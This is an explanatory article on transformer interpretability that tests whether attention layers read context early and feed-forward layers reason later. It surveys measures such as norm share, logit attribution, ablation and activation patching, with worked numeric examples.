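# Two-stage inference in transformers: do attention layers read the input first and feed-forward layers reason afterwards?

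## What do attention and feed-forward sublayers do, and what does the two-stage account claim?

A transformer is a neural network that processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A transformer language model predicts the next token, appends it to the text and repeats. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation, and nearly all large language models since then have kept its basic plan of stacked layers, often several dozen, each with two sublayers. The attention sublayer copies information from other tokens' positions to the current one. The feed-forward sublayer, also called the FFN or MLP, transforms the vector at each position separately.

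The two-stage account is the hypothesis that a transformer's earlier layers mainly take in the input through attention, and its later layers mainly process it through their feed-forward sublayers. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2024) stated this most directly in *Attend First, Consolidate Later*, after experiments on four models with six or seven billion parameters each. They also suggested that if the upper layers hardly need attention, engineers could skip it there to save computation and memory.

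### One layer, written out

Before the first layer, the model replaces each token with a vector called its embedding. This vector had 512 entries in the 2017 model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. From then on, each position in the text has one running vector, which each sublayer changes only by adding something to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running vector the residual stream and describes it as a communication channel. The stream itself does no processing, but any later sublayer can read what an earlier one added, and the addition stays there unless a later sublayer cancels it.

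With h for the residual stream on its way into a layer, the layer computes:

```
a     = Attention(Norm(h))
m     = FeedForward(Norm(h + a))
new h = h + a + m
```

Here a is the attention sublayer's output and m is the feed-forward sublayer's output. The feed-forward sublayer takes h + a as input, so it can use the attention output from the same layer. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) uses equations of this form for the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 models.

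Norm stands for normalisation, which brings a vector to a standard scale before it enters a sublayer. The older version, LayerNorm, subtracts the mean of the vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. RMSNorm skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. The choice makes little difference to the equations. *Beyond Importance* (2026) gives the same two for GPT-2 small, which uses LayerNorm, and Qwen2.5-1.5B, which uses RMSNorm.

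The position of the normalisation matters more. In the equations above, it changes only the copy of h that a sublayer reads, not h itself. Each layer therefore adds a + m to the stream, and the stream at the top of the stack is the embedding plus every a and m from below. Because this is a simple sum, we can ask how much a given sublayer contributed. Vaswani and colleagues put the normalisation after the addition, as LayerNorm(x + Sublayer(x)), which rescales the running total at every step, so the result is no longer a plain sum of sublayer outputs. Some very recent designs also give up the plain sum. In the family that *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026) covers, each sublayer learns which earlier outputs to draw on, and how strongly.

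Inside the attention sublayer, each position produces three vectors from its normalised stream: a query, a key and a value. To update one position, the sublayer takes the dot product of that position's query with every key, divides by the square root of the key's length d_k, and turns the results into positive weights that sum to one (the softmax function). The output is the sum of the values under those weights:

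```
Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d_k) V
```

In a model that generates text, a mask gives all later positions a weight of zero, so information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones. Each attention sublayer runs several of these operations, called heads, in parallel, and the 2017 model had eight per sublayer. Elhage and colleagues showed that a head's work has two separate parts. The attention weights determine which positions the head copies from, and a separate product of matrices determines what it copies and in what form. A head can therefore change the information it copies, which complicates the two-stage account.

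The feed-forward sublayer is simpler. In its original form it is

```
FFN(x) = max(0, xW₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂
```

The first matrix expands the vector from 512 entries to 2,048, the maximum sets negative entries to zero, and the second matrix shrinks the result back to 512. A layer applies the same weights at every position, and each layer has its own weights. Newer models replace the maximum with a smoother function, but the sublayer still processes each position separately.

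Some models run the two sublayers in parallel, so that both read the same h:

```
new h = h + Attention(Norm(h)) + FeedForward(Norm(h))
```

Some models run the attention and feed-forward sublayers in parallel to gain speed. *GPT-NeoX-20B* (2022) reports that this raised throughput by 15 percent in an earlier code base, with comparable loss early in training. *Command A* (2025) reports equal performance and a significant gain in throughput. In a parallel layer, the feed-forward sublayer cannot use the output of attention from the same layer. Only later layers' feed-forward sublayers can use it, so the top layer's attention output never passes through one. This limitation seems tolerable because, as *Investigating the Role of Feed-Forward Networks in Transformers* (2023) explains, attention's output is small relative to the residual stream to which the layer adds it.

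The parallel design also helps to distinguish the order of sublayers within a layer from the order between layers. Every sequential layer runs attention first by design, whereas the two-stage account concerns the order between layers. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024) examined Pythia, which has parallel sublayers, and GPT-2, Phi and Llama, which have sequential ones. They found most of their depth patterns in both kinds of model.

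### Why the work could divide at all

Only attention can bring in information from another token. Elhage and colleagues give the extreme case of a model with no layers, which predicts from the current token alone and can at best learn which word tends to follow which ("Obama" after "Barack"). Adding any number of feed-forward sublayers without attention would not change this. Such a model would make the same prediction after "What is the capital of Italy?" as after any other question mark.

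Attention depends less on feed-forward sublayers than they depend on attention. Only attention can move information between positions, but it can also do some of the processing that people usually credit to feed-forward sublayers. *A Controlled Study of Attention-Only Transformers* (2026) compares models trained with and without feed-forward sublayers. Removing them at equal depth raised validation loss by 0.47 nats, which means that the probability of the correct next token fell by more than a third on (geometric) average. The study attributes most of this increase to the missing parameters. On its data, the particular form of the feed-forward function mattered little, and the gap that remained was in predictions from little context.

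In ordinary models, attention and feed-forward sublayers seem to specialise. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) repeats the usual summary that attention routes and combines information across positions, while feed-forward sublayers often transform features and retrieve facts. *Large Vision-Language Models Get Lost in Attention* (2026) reports a similar contrast, measured in 15 variants of models that take images as well as text. Attention mostly rearranged directions that the vectors already contained, while feed-forward sublayers mostly added new ones.

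The summary above would still be true if attention routed information and feed-forward sublayers transformed it to the same extent in every layer. The two-stage account also requires the balance between them to shift with depth, and nothing in the architecture causes this shift. Nearly every layer has both sublayers (except in models like those in *FFN Fusion* (2025), where some layers have no attention), and Ben-Artzy and Schwartz stress that all layers are defined the same way. Csordás and colleagues add that the outputs of all sublayers have the same expected size before training.

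The residual stream grows as sublayers add their outputs to it, so an output of a given size changes the stream's direction less in later layers than in earlier ones. This effect is built into the architecture and weakens attention and feed-forward sublayers alike. If the balance between the two changes with depth, the model must have learned that change.

### The capital of Italy, layer by layer

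Suppose the prompt is "What is the capital of Italy?" and the model has 32 layers, like the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2. The two-stage account is a hypothesis still to be tested, and parts of it already look doubtful. It would describe what happens as follows.

At the bottom of the stack, each position holds only the embedding of its own token. The last position, from which the model will predict its answer, holds a question mark. In the lower layers, attention carries information from earlier positions to later ones. The position of "Italy" receives some information about "capital of", and the last position receives both the country and the fact that the question asks for a capital. Somewhere between the middle of the stack and two thirds of the way up, the last vector contains everything the answer requires. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz tested this by replacing the vectors for "Italy" with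 those for "France" at various depths. Once the last vector contains this information, the feed-forward sublayers do most of the computation that turns "capital" and "Italy" into "Rome" and raises its score above that of, say, "Milan". After the top layer, the model multiplies the last vector by an output matrix to get a score for each token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities.

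The claim that feed-forward layers reason afterwards has some support. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, decoded the residual stream of GPT-2 Medium after each layer as if it were the final one. When the question was about the capital of Poland, the top prediction at layer 18 of 24 was still "Poland", and the feed-forward sublayer of layer 19 then changed it to "Warsaw".

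The evidence is weaker for the claim that attention does its part early. In *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024) looked for the heads that carry the country's name to the last position of GPT-2 small, and found the two main ones in the tenth and eleventh of its twelve layers. One of the two had learned to map countries to capitals by itself, so part of the "processing" happened in attention. Both traces come from 2019 GPT-2 models and very simple prompts, though both teams report similar patterns in larger models.

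All of this takes place within one forward pass, a single run of the data from the bottom of the stack to the top. The two supposed stages are different from prefill and decode, the phases into which engineers divide the work of running a language model as a service. As *Queueing, Predictions, and LLMs* (2025) explains, the model processes all tokens of the prompt in parallel during prefill, then generates new tokens one at a time during decode. In both phases, every token goes through every layer, including the attention and feed-forward sublayers. The two pairs are easy to confuse because prefill sounds like reading, and *Rethinking LLM Inference Bottlenecks* (2025) also calls it "summarization". The model produces the prediction of "Rome" when the last prompt token passes through the stack, so both supposed stages are over by the end of prefill.

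The two stages occur within each pass through the model's layers, so they are different from the steps of a written chain of thought, the intermediate text that many models produce before they answer. A model that writes 200 tokens of this text runs through its layers once for each token. If the two-stage account is right, it goes through both stages 200 times. A model can work through a long problem in writing even if no single pass does much that could be called reasoning.

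### Three claims in one

The two-stage account bundles together three claims, and evidence for one of them often passes for evidence for all.

The reading claim is that a model takes in its context mainly in the earlier layers. It would count against this claim if scrambling the earlier tokens, or switching off attention, in the upper layers alone made a model fail. So would a single late head that carries an indispensable word, as Lv and colleagues' heads seem to do. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz found further counterevidence in their own experiments, where their mathematics model dropped to chance on simple sums without its upper attention sublayers. The word "mainly" allows for some exceptions, so it matters whether such cases are rare or typical. The timing also depends on the position, because the last position cannot collect a useful description of Italy until earlier layers have built one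 at the position of "Italy".

The dominance claim is that attention outweighs the feed-forward sublayers in the earlier layers and that the reverse holds in the later ones. It would be false if feed-forward sublayers outweighed attention in every layer, or if the ratio between the two stayed the same from the first layer to the last. The result depends heavily on the measure, because the size of an output, the damage from removing it and its effect on the final score may rank the sublayers differently.

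The dominance claim and the reading claim can each hold without the other. A head that copies the one word the answer depends on may write only a small vector, so attention can be decisive in a layer where its output is small. A large attention output may also contain no context, because a position can attend to itself. Elhage and colleagues noticed heads that mostly do this and may serve to delete information from the residual stream.

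The order can also be more complicated than attention first and feed-forward sublayers second. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes work by Nanda and colleagues on prompts about athletes. In that work, early attention combines the parts of the athlete's name, feed-forward sublayers then determine the sport at the position of the name, and later attention heads extract it.

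The reasoning claim interprets the first part of the stack as understanding the input and the second part as reasoning about it. This is the hardest claim to make precise, and researchers do not agree on the labels for the stages. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz write of "consolidating" information, and in their conclusion they place the deciphering of meaning in the second phase. *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* (2026), using the capital of France as its example, places reasoning in the middle layers and putting the answer into words in the final layers. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (2025) also assigns multi-step reasoning mainly to the middle layers. In *Attention Heads of Large Language Models*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024) sort the functions of heads into four stages, including reasoning, but deny that a model goes through them linearly.

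The standard example, going from Italy to Rome, only requires recalling a stored fact, so it doesn't test whether the later layers reason. A fairer test would be a question that needs an intermediate result, such as the capital of the country where Verdi was born. If the later layers only sharpened an existing prediction on such questions, that would be evidence against the reasoning claim. Csordás and colleagues suspect that the second half of the models they studied does roughly this.

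The two-stage account would also be weakened if the reasoning depended on attention. Chen, Bruna and Bietti (2024), in *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning*, trained models on an artificial task in which the next token depended partly on common word pairs and partly on the context. The feed-forward sublayers tended to learn the word pairs, and attention did the reasoning from context. They saw a similar split when they removed components from trained Pythia models and tested them on simple reasoning tasks.

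## How can one tell which sublayer is doing the work?

One can measure a sublayer's contribution by the length of its output, its effect on the answer's score, or the damage from removing it. These measures can rank the attention and feed-forward sublayers differently, even in a single layer with two-dimensional vectors.

Suppose the residual stream enters the top layer as (10, 0). Attention adds (0, 2) and the feed-forward sublayer adds (6, 0), so the stream leaves as (16, 2). The model reads the answer's score along the second axis, after dividing by the vector's length. The length is √(16² + 2²) = 16.12, so the score is 2/16.12 = 0.124. (RMSNorm's divisor differs from the length only by a constant factor.)

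The feed-forward output is three times as long as the attention output and makes up 75 percent of their summed lengths. But it is zero along the second axis, so the whole score comes from attention and would be zero without it. The feed-forward output only lowers the score, by making the stream longer. Without it, the stream would be (10, 2), with a length of 10.20, and the score would rise to 0.196.

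The example removes the attention output a while holding the feed-forward output m fixed at (6, 0). In a sequential layer, removing a would usually change m as well, so the measured effect of attention would include both changes.

### Length and direction

Norm share compares the lengths of the two outputs within one layer:

```
norm share of attention    = ‖a‖ / (‖a‖ + ‖m‖)
norm share of feed-forward = ‖m‖ / (‖a‖ + ‖m‖)
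```

Csordás and colleagues instead divide each output by the length of the stream it joins, which gives ‖a‖/‖h‖ for attention and ‖m‖/‖h + a‖ for the feed-forward sublayer. In the example, these relative norms are 0.20 and 0.59. This matters because residual streams grow with depth. If the stream had entered as (100, 0), the relative norms would have been 0.02 and 0.06, but the feed-forward norm share would still have been 75 percent. A late feed-forward sublayer can therefore have a large norm share in a layer that barely changes the stream. Training could offset the growth by giving later layers larger weights, but most training includes weight decay, which discourages large weights.

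Lengths also leave out direction. If attention added (0, 2) and the feed-forward sublayer added (0, −2), each would have a norm share of 50 percent and the layer would do nothing. Cosine similarity supplies some of the missing information:

```
attention:    cos(a, h)     = (a · h) / (‖a‖ ‖h‖)
feed-forward: cos(m, h + a) = (m · (h + a)) / (‖m‖ ‖h + a‖)
```

A cosine near zero suggests that a sublayer writes something new, a positive cosine that it strengthens what the stream already holds, and a negative cosine that it erases some of it. In the example, the cosine is 0 for attention and 0.98 for the feed-forward sublayer. Csordás and colleagues note two limits. These interpretations are only approximate, because models probably store more features than they have dimensions by letting the features' directions overlap. A sublayer can also strengthen an old feature and write a new one in the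 same vector, and the cosine then barely reflects the new one. An output of (6, 2) would supply the whole answer in the example, yet its cosine with (10, 0) is 0.95.

A few very large entries, known as massive activations, can dominate both lengths and cosines. Two vectors that share one entry of 1,000 have a cosine similarity of about 0.996 even if their other 4,000 entries are unrelated ones and minus ones. Massive activations can also dominate averages over positions, so the result depends on whether a study averages the lengths before computing each sublayer's share or computes the shares at each position and then averages them. Suppose both sublayers write vectors of length 1 at all of 100 positions, except that the feed-forward output has length 1,000 at one of them. The feed-forward sublayer's share of the average lengths is then 92 percent, while the average of its shares is just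 over 50 percent.

A long output vector may not matter to the answer either. Yu and Ananiadou (2023), in *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, tested this on single feed-forward neurons, each of which adds a multiple of one fixed vector to the residual stream. They zeroed ten neurons per question in Llama-7B, where the average probability of the correct word was originally 21.5 percent. That probability rose to 22.6 percent when they zeroed the neurons that wrote the longest vectors, and fell to 9.2 percent when they zeroed neurons chosen by their effect on the word's log probability.

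### Counting directions

A sublayer may also change how many directions a text's vectors use. To measure this, researchers stack the vectors of all tokens into a matrix and compute its singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …, which give the strength of the vectors along a set of perpendicular directions. The ordinary rank counts every singular value above zero, which makes it highly sensitive to noise, as *Mixtures of Subspaces for Bandwidth Efficient Context Parallel Training* (2026) points out. Effective rank discounts the weak directions, and it comes in several versions:

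```
entropy version:   exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ),  where pᵢ = σᵢ / Σσⱼ
stable rank:       Σσᵢ² / σ₁²
threshold version: smallest r with  σ₁² + … + σᵣ² ≥ τ · Σσᵢ²
```

Effective ranks from two papers are comparable only if the definitions match. For singular values of 10, 1, 1 and 1, the entropy version gives 2.2, the stable rank is 1.03, and the threshold version gives 1 if τ is 95 percent and 3 if it is 99 percent. *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (2026) uses the threshold version.

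To separate the effects of the sublayers, *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* (2026) computes effective rank before attention, after adding the attention output, and after adding the feed-forward output in each layer it studies. *How Language Models Compress and Compare* (2026) takes the same measurements and divides each change in rank by the rank before it, so that a change from 10 to 11 counts as much as one from 100 to 110.

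Massive activations also distort effective rank. They make the first singular value so large that the effective rank drops towards one, even if the remaining entries are as varied as before. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) describes a "compression" stage that arises this way. A sublayer that uses more directions also isn't necessarily doing more work. Random noise would raise the effective rank, while copying one decisive name might hardly change it. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) measures use more directly by counting how many dimensions of an output are enough to recover 99 percent of the performance lost when the output is zeroed.

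Subspace measures compare sets of directions. *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* (2026) computes the mean cosine of the angles between the set of main directions that attention writes to and the set that the feed-forward sublayer reads from. The mean is 1 if the sets coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular. It was 0.92 in small networks that had learned modular addition, but about as high in networks that had not learned to generalise. A high overlap shows that attention can pass information to the feed-forward sublayer, but not that a particular answer depends on that information.

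### Attention weights and attention sinks

Many studies plot attention weights as a map of what a model uses. However, a weight only sets the proportion in which a token's value vector enters the output. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, wrote a head's output at position i as

```
outputᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ f(xⱼ)
```

where αᵢⱼ is the weight that position i gives to position j, and f(xⱼ) is the vector at j after the head's value and output matrices have transformed it. Position j therefore contributes a vector of length αᵢⱼ‖f(xⱼ)‖, and a large weight on a tiny vector adds almost nothing.

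This is common because of attention sinks, tokens that draw attention without supplying content. Attention weights must sum to one, so a head with nothing useful to copy still has to put its weight somewhere, often on the first token. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) proves that if a head puts all its weight on one token and writes nothing, that token's value vector must be zero. In trained models the vector is short but not zero. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) finds that the first token's value vector is 3 to 10 times shorter than a typical one in the same head.

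Suppose the first token has a weight of 0.9 and a transformed vector of length 0.1, while "Italy" has a weight of 0.1 and a transformed vector of length 1. "Italy" then contributes slightly more (0.10 against 0.09), although a plot of the weights would show little besides the first token. Results from changing the softmax support this explanation of sinks. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) covers one method that lets the weights sum to less than one. With this method, the first token's share of attention fell from 65 to 3.3 percent.

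Sinks can affect a head's output. *Contribution Weights* (2026) finds that their value vectors tend to point away from those of content tokens, so a moderate weight on a sink cancels part of what the head would otherwise write. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a sink with a long value vector can dominate the output at many positions. Such a sink would raise attention's norm share while adding much the same vector at each of those positions.

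Attention weights also don't measure how much of its own vector a position keeps. *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2021) compared the length of what a position receives from other tokens with the length of what it keeps. In BERT-base, a model trained to fill in missing words, other tokens' share was 97.1 percent when calculated from attention weights alone, but 18.8 percent when the calculation included the transformed vectors, the residual connection and normalisation.

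That correction accounts for the size of the vector that attention adds to the residual stream, but not for the vector's effect on the output. Later layers may not use a large vector, or may depend on a small one. Attention weights also cannot show which sublayer dominates, because feed-forward sublayers have none.

### Direct logit attribution

When the final residual stream is a plain sum of outputs, the score of a possible next token is a sum too. Direct logit attribution splits that score into the amounts that each component adds:

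```
direct contribution of component i = (u · cᵢ) / s
```

Here cᵢ is the component's output at the last position, u is the token's row of the output matrix, and s is the factor the final normalisation divides by. In the two-dimensional example, u is (0, 1) and s is 16.12, so attention contributes 0.124 and the feed-forward sublayer contributes zero.

The factor s depends on every component at once. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) fixes s at its value from the ordinary run, which makes each contribution linear. *Sparsity Moves Computation* (2026) trains small models without normalisation, so they have no s to fix, and reports the fraction of the correct score that comes from each type of sublayer. These fractions are hard to interpret when contributions have opposite signs. If attention adds 5 and the feed-forward sublayer subtracts 4, the total is 1, and their shares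 are 500 percent and −400 percent.

A higher score does not necessarily make a token more likely, since its competitors' scores may rise as well. Yu and Ananiadou give an example with four tokens whose scores are 1, 2, 3 and 4. Adding 3 to the first score and 1 to each of the others raises the first token's probability from 3 to 20 percent. Adding 6 and 4 instead gives exactly the same probabilities. They therefore measure how much a vector v raises the log probability of the word w, given the stream h that it joins:

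```
importance of v = log p(w | h + v) − log p(w | h)
```

Both versions count only what a component adds to the answer directly. An early feed-forward sublayer may identify Italy as a country, and every later step may depend on this, yet the sublayer's direct contribution to "Rome" can be zero. Yu and Ananiadou use a separate score to find neurons that contribute by activating others. Direct attribution can also credit the wrong type of sublayer. If a feed-forward sublayer produces "Rome" at the position of "Italy" and an attention head in a later layer copies it to the last position, direct attribution at the last position credits only attention.

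### Ablation and self-repair

Ablation includes the indirect effects. Researchers replace a component's output A(x) on prompt x with something else, let the later layers run on the altered stream, and measure how much the loss rises:

```
Δ = loss with A(x) replaced − loss of the intact model

zero ablation:        replace A(x) with 0
mean ablation:        replace A(x) with the average of A(x′) over other prompts
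resampling ablation:  replace A(x) with A(x′) from one random prompt
```

According to Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, such a replacement does damage in two ways. It deletes information about the prompt, which is the effect one wants to measure. It may also insert misleading information, which they call spoofing, and cause later layers to process the prompt as if it were a different one or unlike any training input.

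Setting a component's output to zero is especially risky because there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for that component, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) explains that zeroing even an irrelevant output can push relevant components in later layers outside their normal range.

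Li and Janson estimated the size of this problem by searching for the constant replacement that does the least damage. No replacement that is independent of the prompt can do better on average than the best constant, so any damage beyond what the best constant does must come from spoofing. They tested GPT-2 small on sentences in which it has to name the person who receives something. For the median component, the best constant they found did 11.1 percent as much damage as zero ablation, 33.0 percent as much as mean ablation and 17.7 percent as much as resampling. This is a single task on a small model, but it suggests that most of the damage measured by zero ablation can be an artefact of the method.

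Mean and resampling ablation keep the model closer to its usual range but, as *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out, they delete only information that varies across the chosen prompts. If every prompt in the set asks for a capital, the average output still encodes that the question is about capitals. Suppose the feed-forward sublayer in the two-dimensional example adds (6, 0) on every prompt. Mean ablation then leaves the score at 0.124, while zero ablation raises it to 0.196.

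Replacing a sublayer's output with its mean can increase prediction error more than skipping the sublayer. In *Variance Is Not Importance* (2026), skipping the top feed-forward sublayer of a Mistral model raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 3.05 points, while replacing its output with the mean raised it by 4.51.

Ablation can also make an important sublayer appear dispensable, because later layers can compensate for the loss. Researchers call this self-repair. McGrath and colleagues measured each sublayer's importance in a seven-billion-parameter Chinchilla model by direct attribution and by resampling ablation, and the two measures disagreed in most layers. In their examples, after they ablated one attention sublayer, a later one contributed more to the answer, and later feed-forward sublayers that had been lowering the answer's score lowered it less.

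*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) defines self-repair as the change in the score when a component is ablated, minus the change in that component's direct contribution. If a head contributes 0.5 to the score and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. They found that the amount varies widely between heads, and even between tokens for the same head, so there is no standard correction for it.

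Part of self-repair comes from normalisation alone. If nothing else in the model reacts to the ablation, the score changes by

```
Δscore = (s/s′ − 1) · score + (s/s′) · Δdirect
```

where s and s′ are the normalisation factors before and after. Removing an output that points the same way as the rest of the stream shortens the stream, so everything left in it counts for more. This is why the score rises in the two-dimensional example. Removing the feed-forward output changes no direct contribution along the second axis (Δdirect = 0), but s/s′ is 16.12/10.20, or 1.58, and the score grows by 58 percent. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this effect may account for about 30 percent of self-repair.

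Ablating several layers together leaves less room for compensation, but it also takes the model further from its normal range. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) zeroed the attention or the feed-forward outputs of ten consecutive layers at a time. It is also useful to compare the effects of ablating attention, feed-forward sublayers and both together on the same prompts. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026) do this with mean ablation in *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*.

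### Patching and blocking

Activation patching resembles resampling ablation, except that the researcher chooses the other prompt deliberately. To find where a model handles the country in "What is the capital of Italy?", one can run it on the same question about France and save the output of one sublayer, such as the attention output of layer 12. One then runs the question about Italy with the saved output in place of the original and checks whether the answer moves towards "Paris". The usual metric is the logit difference, which here is the score of "Rome" minus the score of "Paris". *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) uses this metric. Both prompts are English questions about capitals, so the patch leaves those features unchanged and gives no information about which components handle them.

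*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains that the direction of the patch affects the result. Putting vectors from a corrupted prompt into a clean run tests whether the original vectors are necessary for the answer, while putting clean vectors into a corrupted run tests whether they are sufficient. If the answer needs both of two components, corrupting either one breaks it, but restoring only one doesn't recover it. If either component is enough by itself, restoring one recovers the answer, and corrupting one has no effect.

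Restoring a single sublayer's output can mislead a test of the two-stage account, because the sublayers work in series. Suppose attention brings "Italy" to the last position and a later feed-forward sublayer turns it into "Rome". Restoring the feed-forward output alone would bring back the answer, because that output was saved from a run in which attention had already supplied "Italy". A researcher who ran only this test would attribute the whole answer to the feed-forward sublayer. Patching the whole residual stream shows that the information is present at a given depth, but not which sublayer put it there.

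*Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) uses two patches to separate the stages. The first copies the residual stream at an earlier position from a successful run into a failed one. The depth at which this stops helping marks where attention has finished reading that position. The second copies feed-forward outputs from a failed run into a successful one, and the damage at each layer indicates how much that layer's feed-forward sublayer contributes.

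To find out when information moves between tokens, Geva and colleagues block attention between them. In every head of a group of neighbouring layers, they set the attention score from the last position to a token such as "Italy" to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes the attention weight zero. If the answer gets worse, the last position was getting information through that link in those layers. If it doesn't, the information may have arrived in a lower layer or may travel through another token.

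Blocking also has a side effect, because the softmax spreads the lost weight over the remaining tokens. In the earlier example, with a weight of 0.9 on the first token and 0.1 on "Italy", blocking the first token would raise the weight on "Italy" to 1 and make its contribution ten times as large. A head that had added very little would then add a lot. Removing a sink can therefore disrupt the model even if the sink provided no useful information.

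### Which measure bears on which claim

The most direct tests of the reading claim are blocking attention and patching earlier tokens' vectors at successive depths. Switching off all attention in the upper layers also tests it, but a failure is hard to interpret because the model may have needed more context or the residual stream may have been unlike any in training. Norm share is little help in testing this claim.

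Testing whether attention or feed-forward sublayers dominate requires a definition of dominance. Norm share and relative norm compare the sizes of the sublayers' outputs, while cosine similarity and effective rank describe how those outputs change the geometry of the residual stream. Direct logit attribution compares immediate contributions to the answer, and ablation compares total effects. A study that uses only one of these measures tests only one version of the claim. The case for a general shift from attention to feed-forward sublayers would be much stronger if output size and ablation damage changed in the same direction with depth, because residual growth and self-repair distort these two measures differently.

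The size and geometry of sublayer outputs are nearly irrelevant to the claim that feed-forward layers do the reasoning. Direct attribution can locate where the answer's score rises, but the rise may only strengthen a result already present in the residual stream. A more informative test would be to ask for the capital of Verdi's native country and patch in late feed-forward outputs from the same question about a composer born elsewhere. If the final answer changed to fit the new country, those outputs would at least carry the result of the intermediate step, identifying the country. Separate patches on attention would still be needed to determine which sublayer computed that result.

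## Which sublayer changes the representation more at each depth?

In the first few layers of GPT-2, Pythia and Phi models, attention adds a longer vector to the representation than the feed-forward sublayer does, but not in later ones. Lad and colleagues reported this in 2024 as one piece of evidence for the hypothesis that language models go through four stages from the first layer to the last.

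### Four stages

The models had between 124 million and 6.9 billion parameters. The team ran them on one million tokens from the Pile, the text collection used to train Pythia. In eight of the models (four GPT-2, four Pythia), they either deleted one layer, so that the residual stream skipped it, or swapped two neighbouring layers. They then compared the next-token predictions with those of the intact model.

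After most of these deletions and swaps, the models kept 72 to 95 percent of their original prediction accuracy without retraining. The main exception was deleting the first layer, which made the models spread their predictions over many tokens. Swapping the top two layers had the same effect on Pythia, while GPT-2 mostly kept its predictions. In the layers between, swapping two layers did less damage than deleting one, which suggests that some of the work can happen in either order.

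Deleting a layer removes both of its sublayers, so these results cannot show which of the two matters more. They give a rough outline of the stack, with a special bottom, a tolerant middle and sometimes a special top. Lad and colleagues filled in that outline with other measurements and with earlier research:

| Stage | Proposed work | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Joins neighbouring tokens into words and names | Deleting the first layer is catastrophic, and attention is at its most local |
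| Feature engineering | Builds up features of the text, such as its sentiment | Simple classifiers can read such features increasingly well, but the logit lens shows little progress towards the final prediction |
| Prediction ensembling | Turns features into candidates for the next token | Neurons that promote particular tokens appear |
| Residual sharpening | Removes features that add noise to the prediction | Neurons that suppress tokens outnumber those that promote them |

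The evidence that attention is local is that early layers put a larger share of their attention weight on the previous five tokens than later layers do. Csordás and colleagues object that a falling share doesn't mean attention gathers less context, because later heads may attend further back or to more tokens.

The length of attention's output divided by the length of the feed-forward output measures the balance between the sublayers. This ratio is high in the early layers and lower in later ones, though in GPT-2 it rises again in the last layer. The length of the feed-forward output alone grows with depth and peaks in the final layers in all 11 models. This growth is weaker evidence of the balance than it looks, because the residual stream grows too and the measurement doesn't include attention's output.

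The neurons in the last two stages are feed-forward neurons, each of which writes a fixed vector. Multiplying that vector by the output matrix gives the neuron's direct effect on every token's score. A prediction neuron strongly raises the scores of a limited group of tokens, such as those ending in "-ing", and a suppression neuron lowers the scores of such a group. Lad and colleagues found that prediction neurons become common in the second half of the stack and peak at about 85 percent of depth. Suppression neurons then increase sharply and outnumber them in the last few layers, while the model's prediction becomes more certain.

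These counts show where feed-forward sublayers begin to write in terms of the output vocabulary, but not that they take over from attention, because attention heads weren't counted in the same way and some are also known to suppress tokens. The classification also depends only on a neuron's weights, so a neuron that almost never fires would count as much as one that fires on every sentence.

The swapping experiment gives better evidence of a change halfway through the network. For Pythia 1.4B and GPT-2 XL, the researchers compared each sublayer's output in its usual place with its output after its layer was swapped with a neighbour. In the second stage, a relocated feed-forward sublayer's output was closer to that of the layer it had replaced than to its own usual output. Neighbouring layers there seem to do overlapping work, and what a sublayer does depends partly on its input. Past the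 midpoint, feed-forward sublayers were more specialised. They kept writing in their own direction wherever they were placed, and that direction was nearly perpendicular to what their neighbours wrote.

The pattern for attention varied between models. In the upper half of GPT-2 XL, the attention outputs of neighbouring layers became more alike, while in Pythia 1.4B they became nearly perpendicular. The two models have about the same number of parameters, but GPT-2 XL has 48 layers to Pythia's 24 and was trained with dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network), which may encourage redundancy.

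### Two versions of the same paper

The two main versions of the paper place the shift from attention-heavy to feed-forward-heavy computation at different depths. The 2024 version lists attention-heavy computation under feature engineering in its summary table, and its text puts the shift at the start of prediction ensembling, about halfway through the layers. The June 2025 revision associates attention-heavy computation with detokenization, and the growth of feed-forward outputs with residual sharpening.

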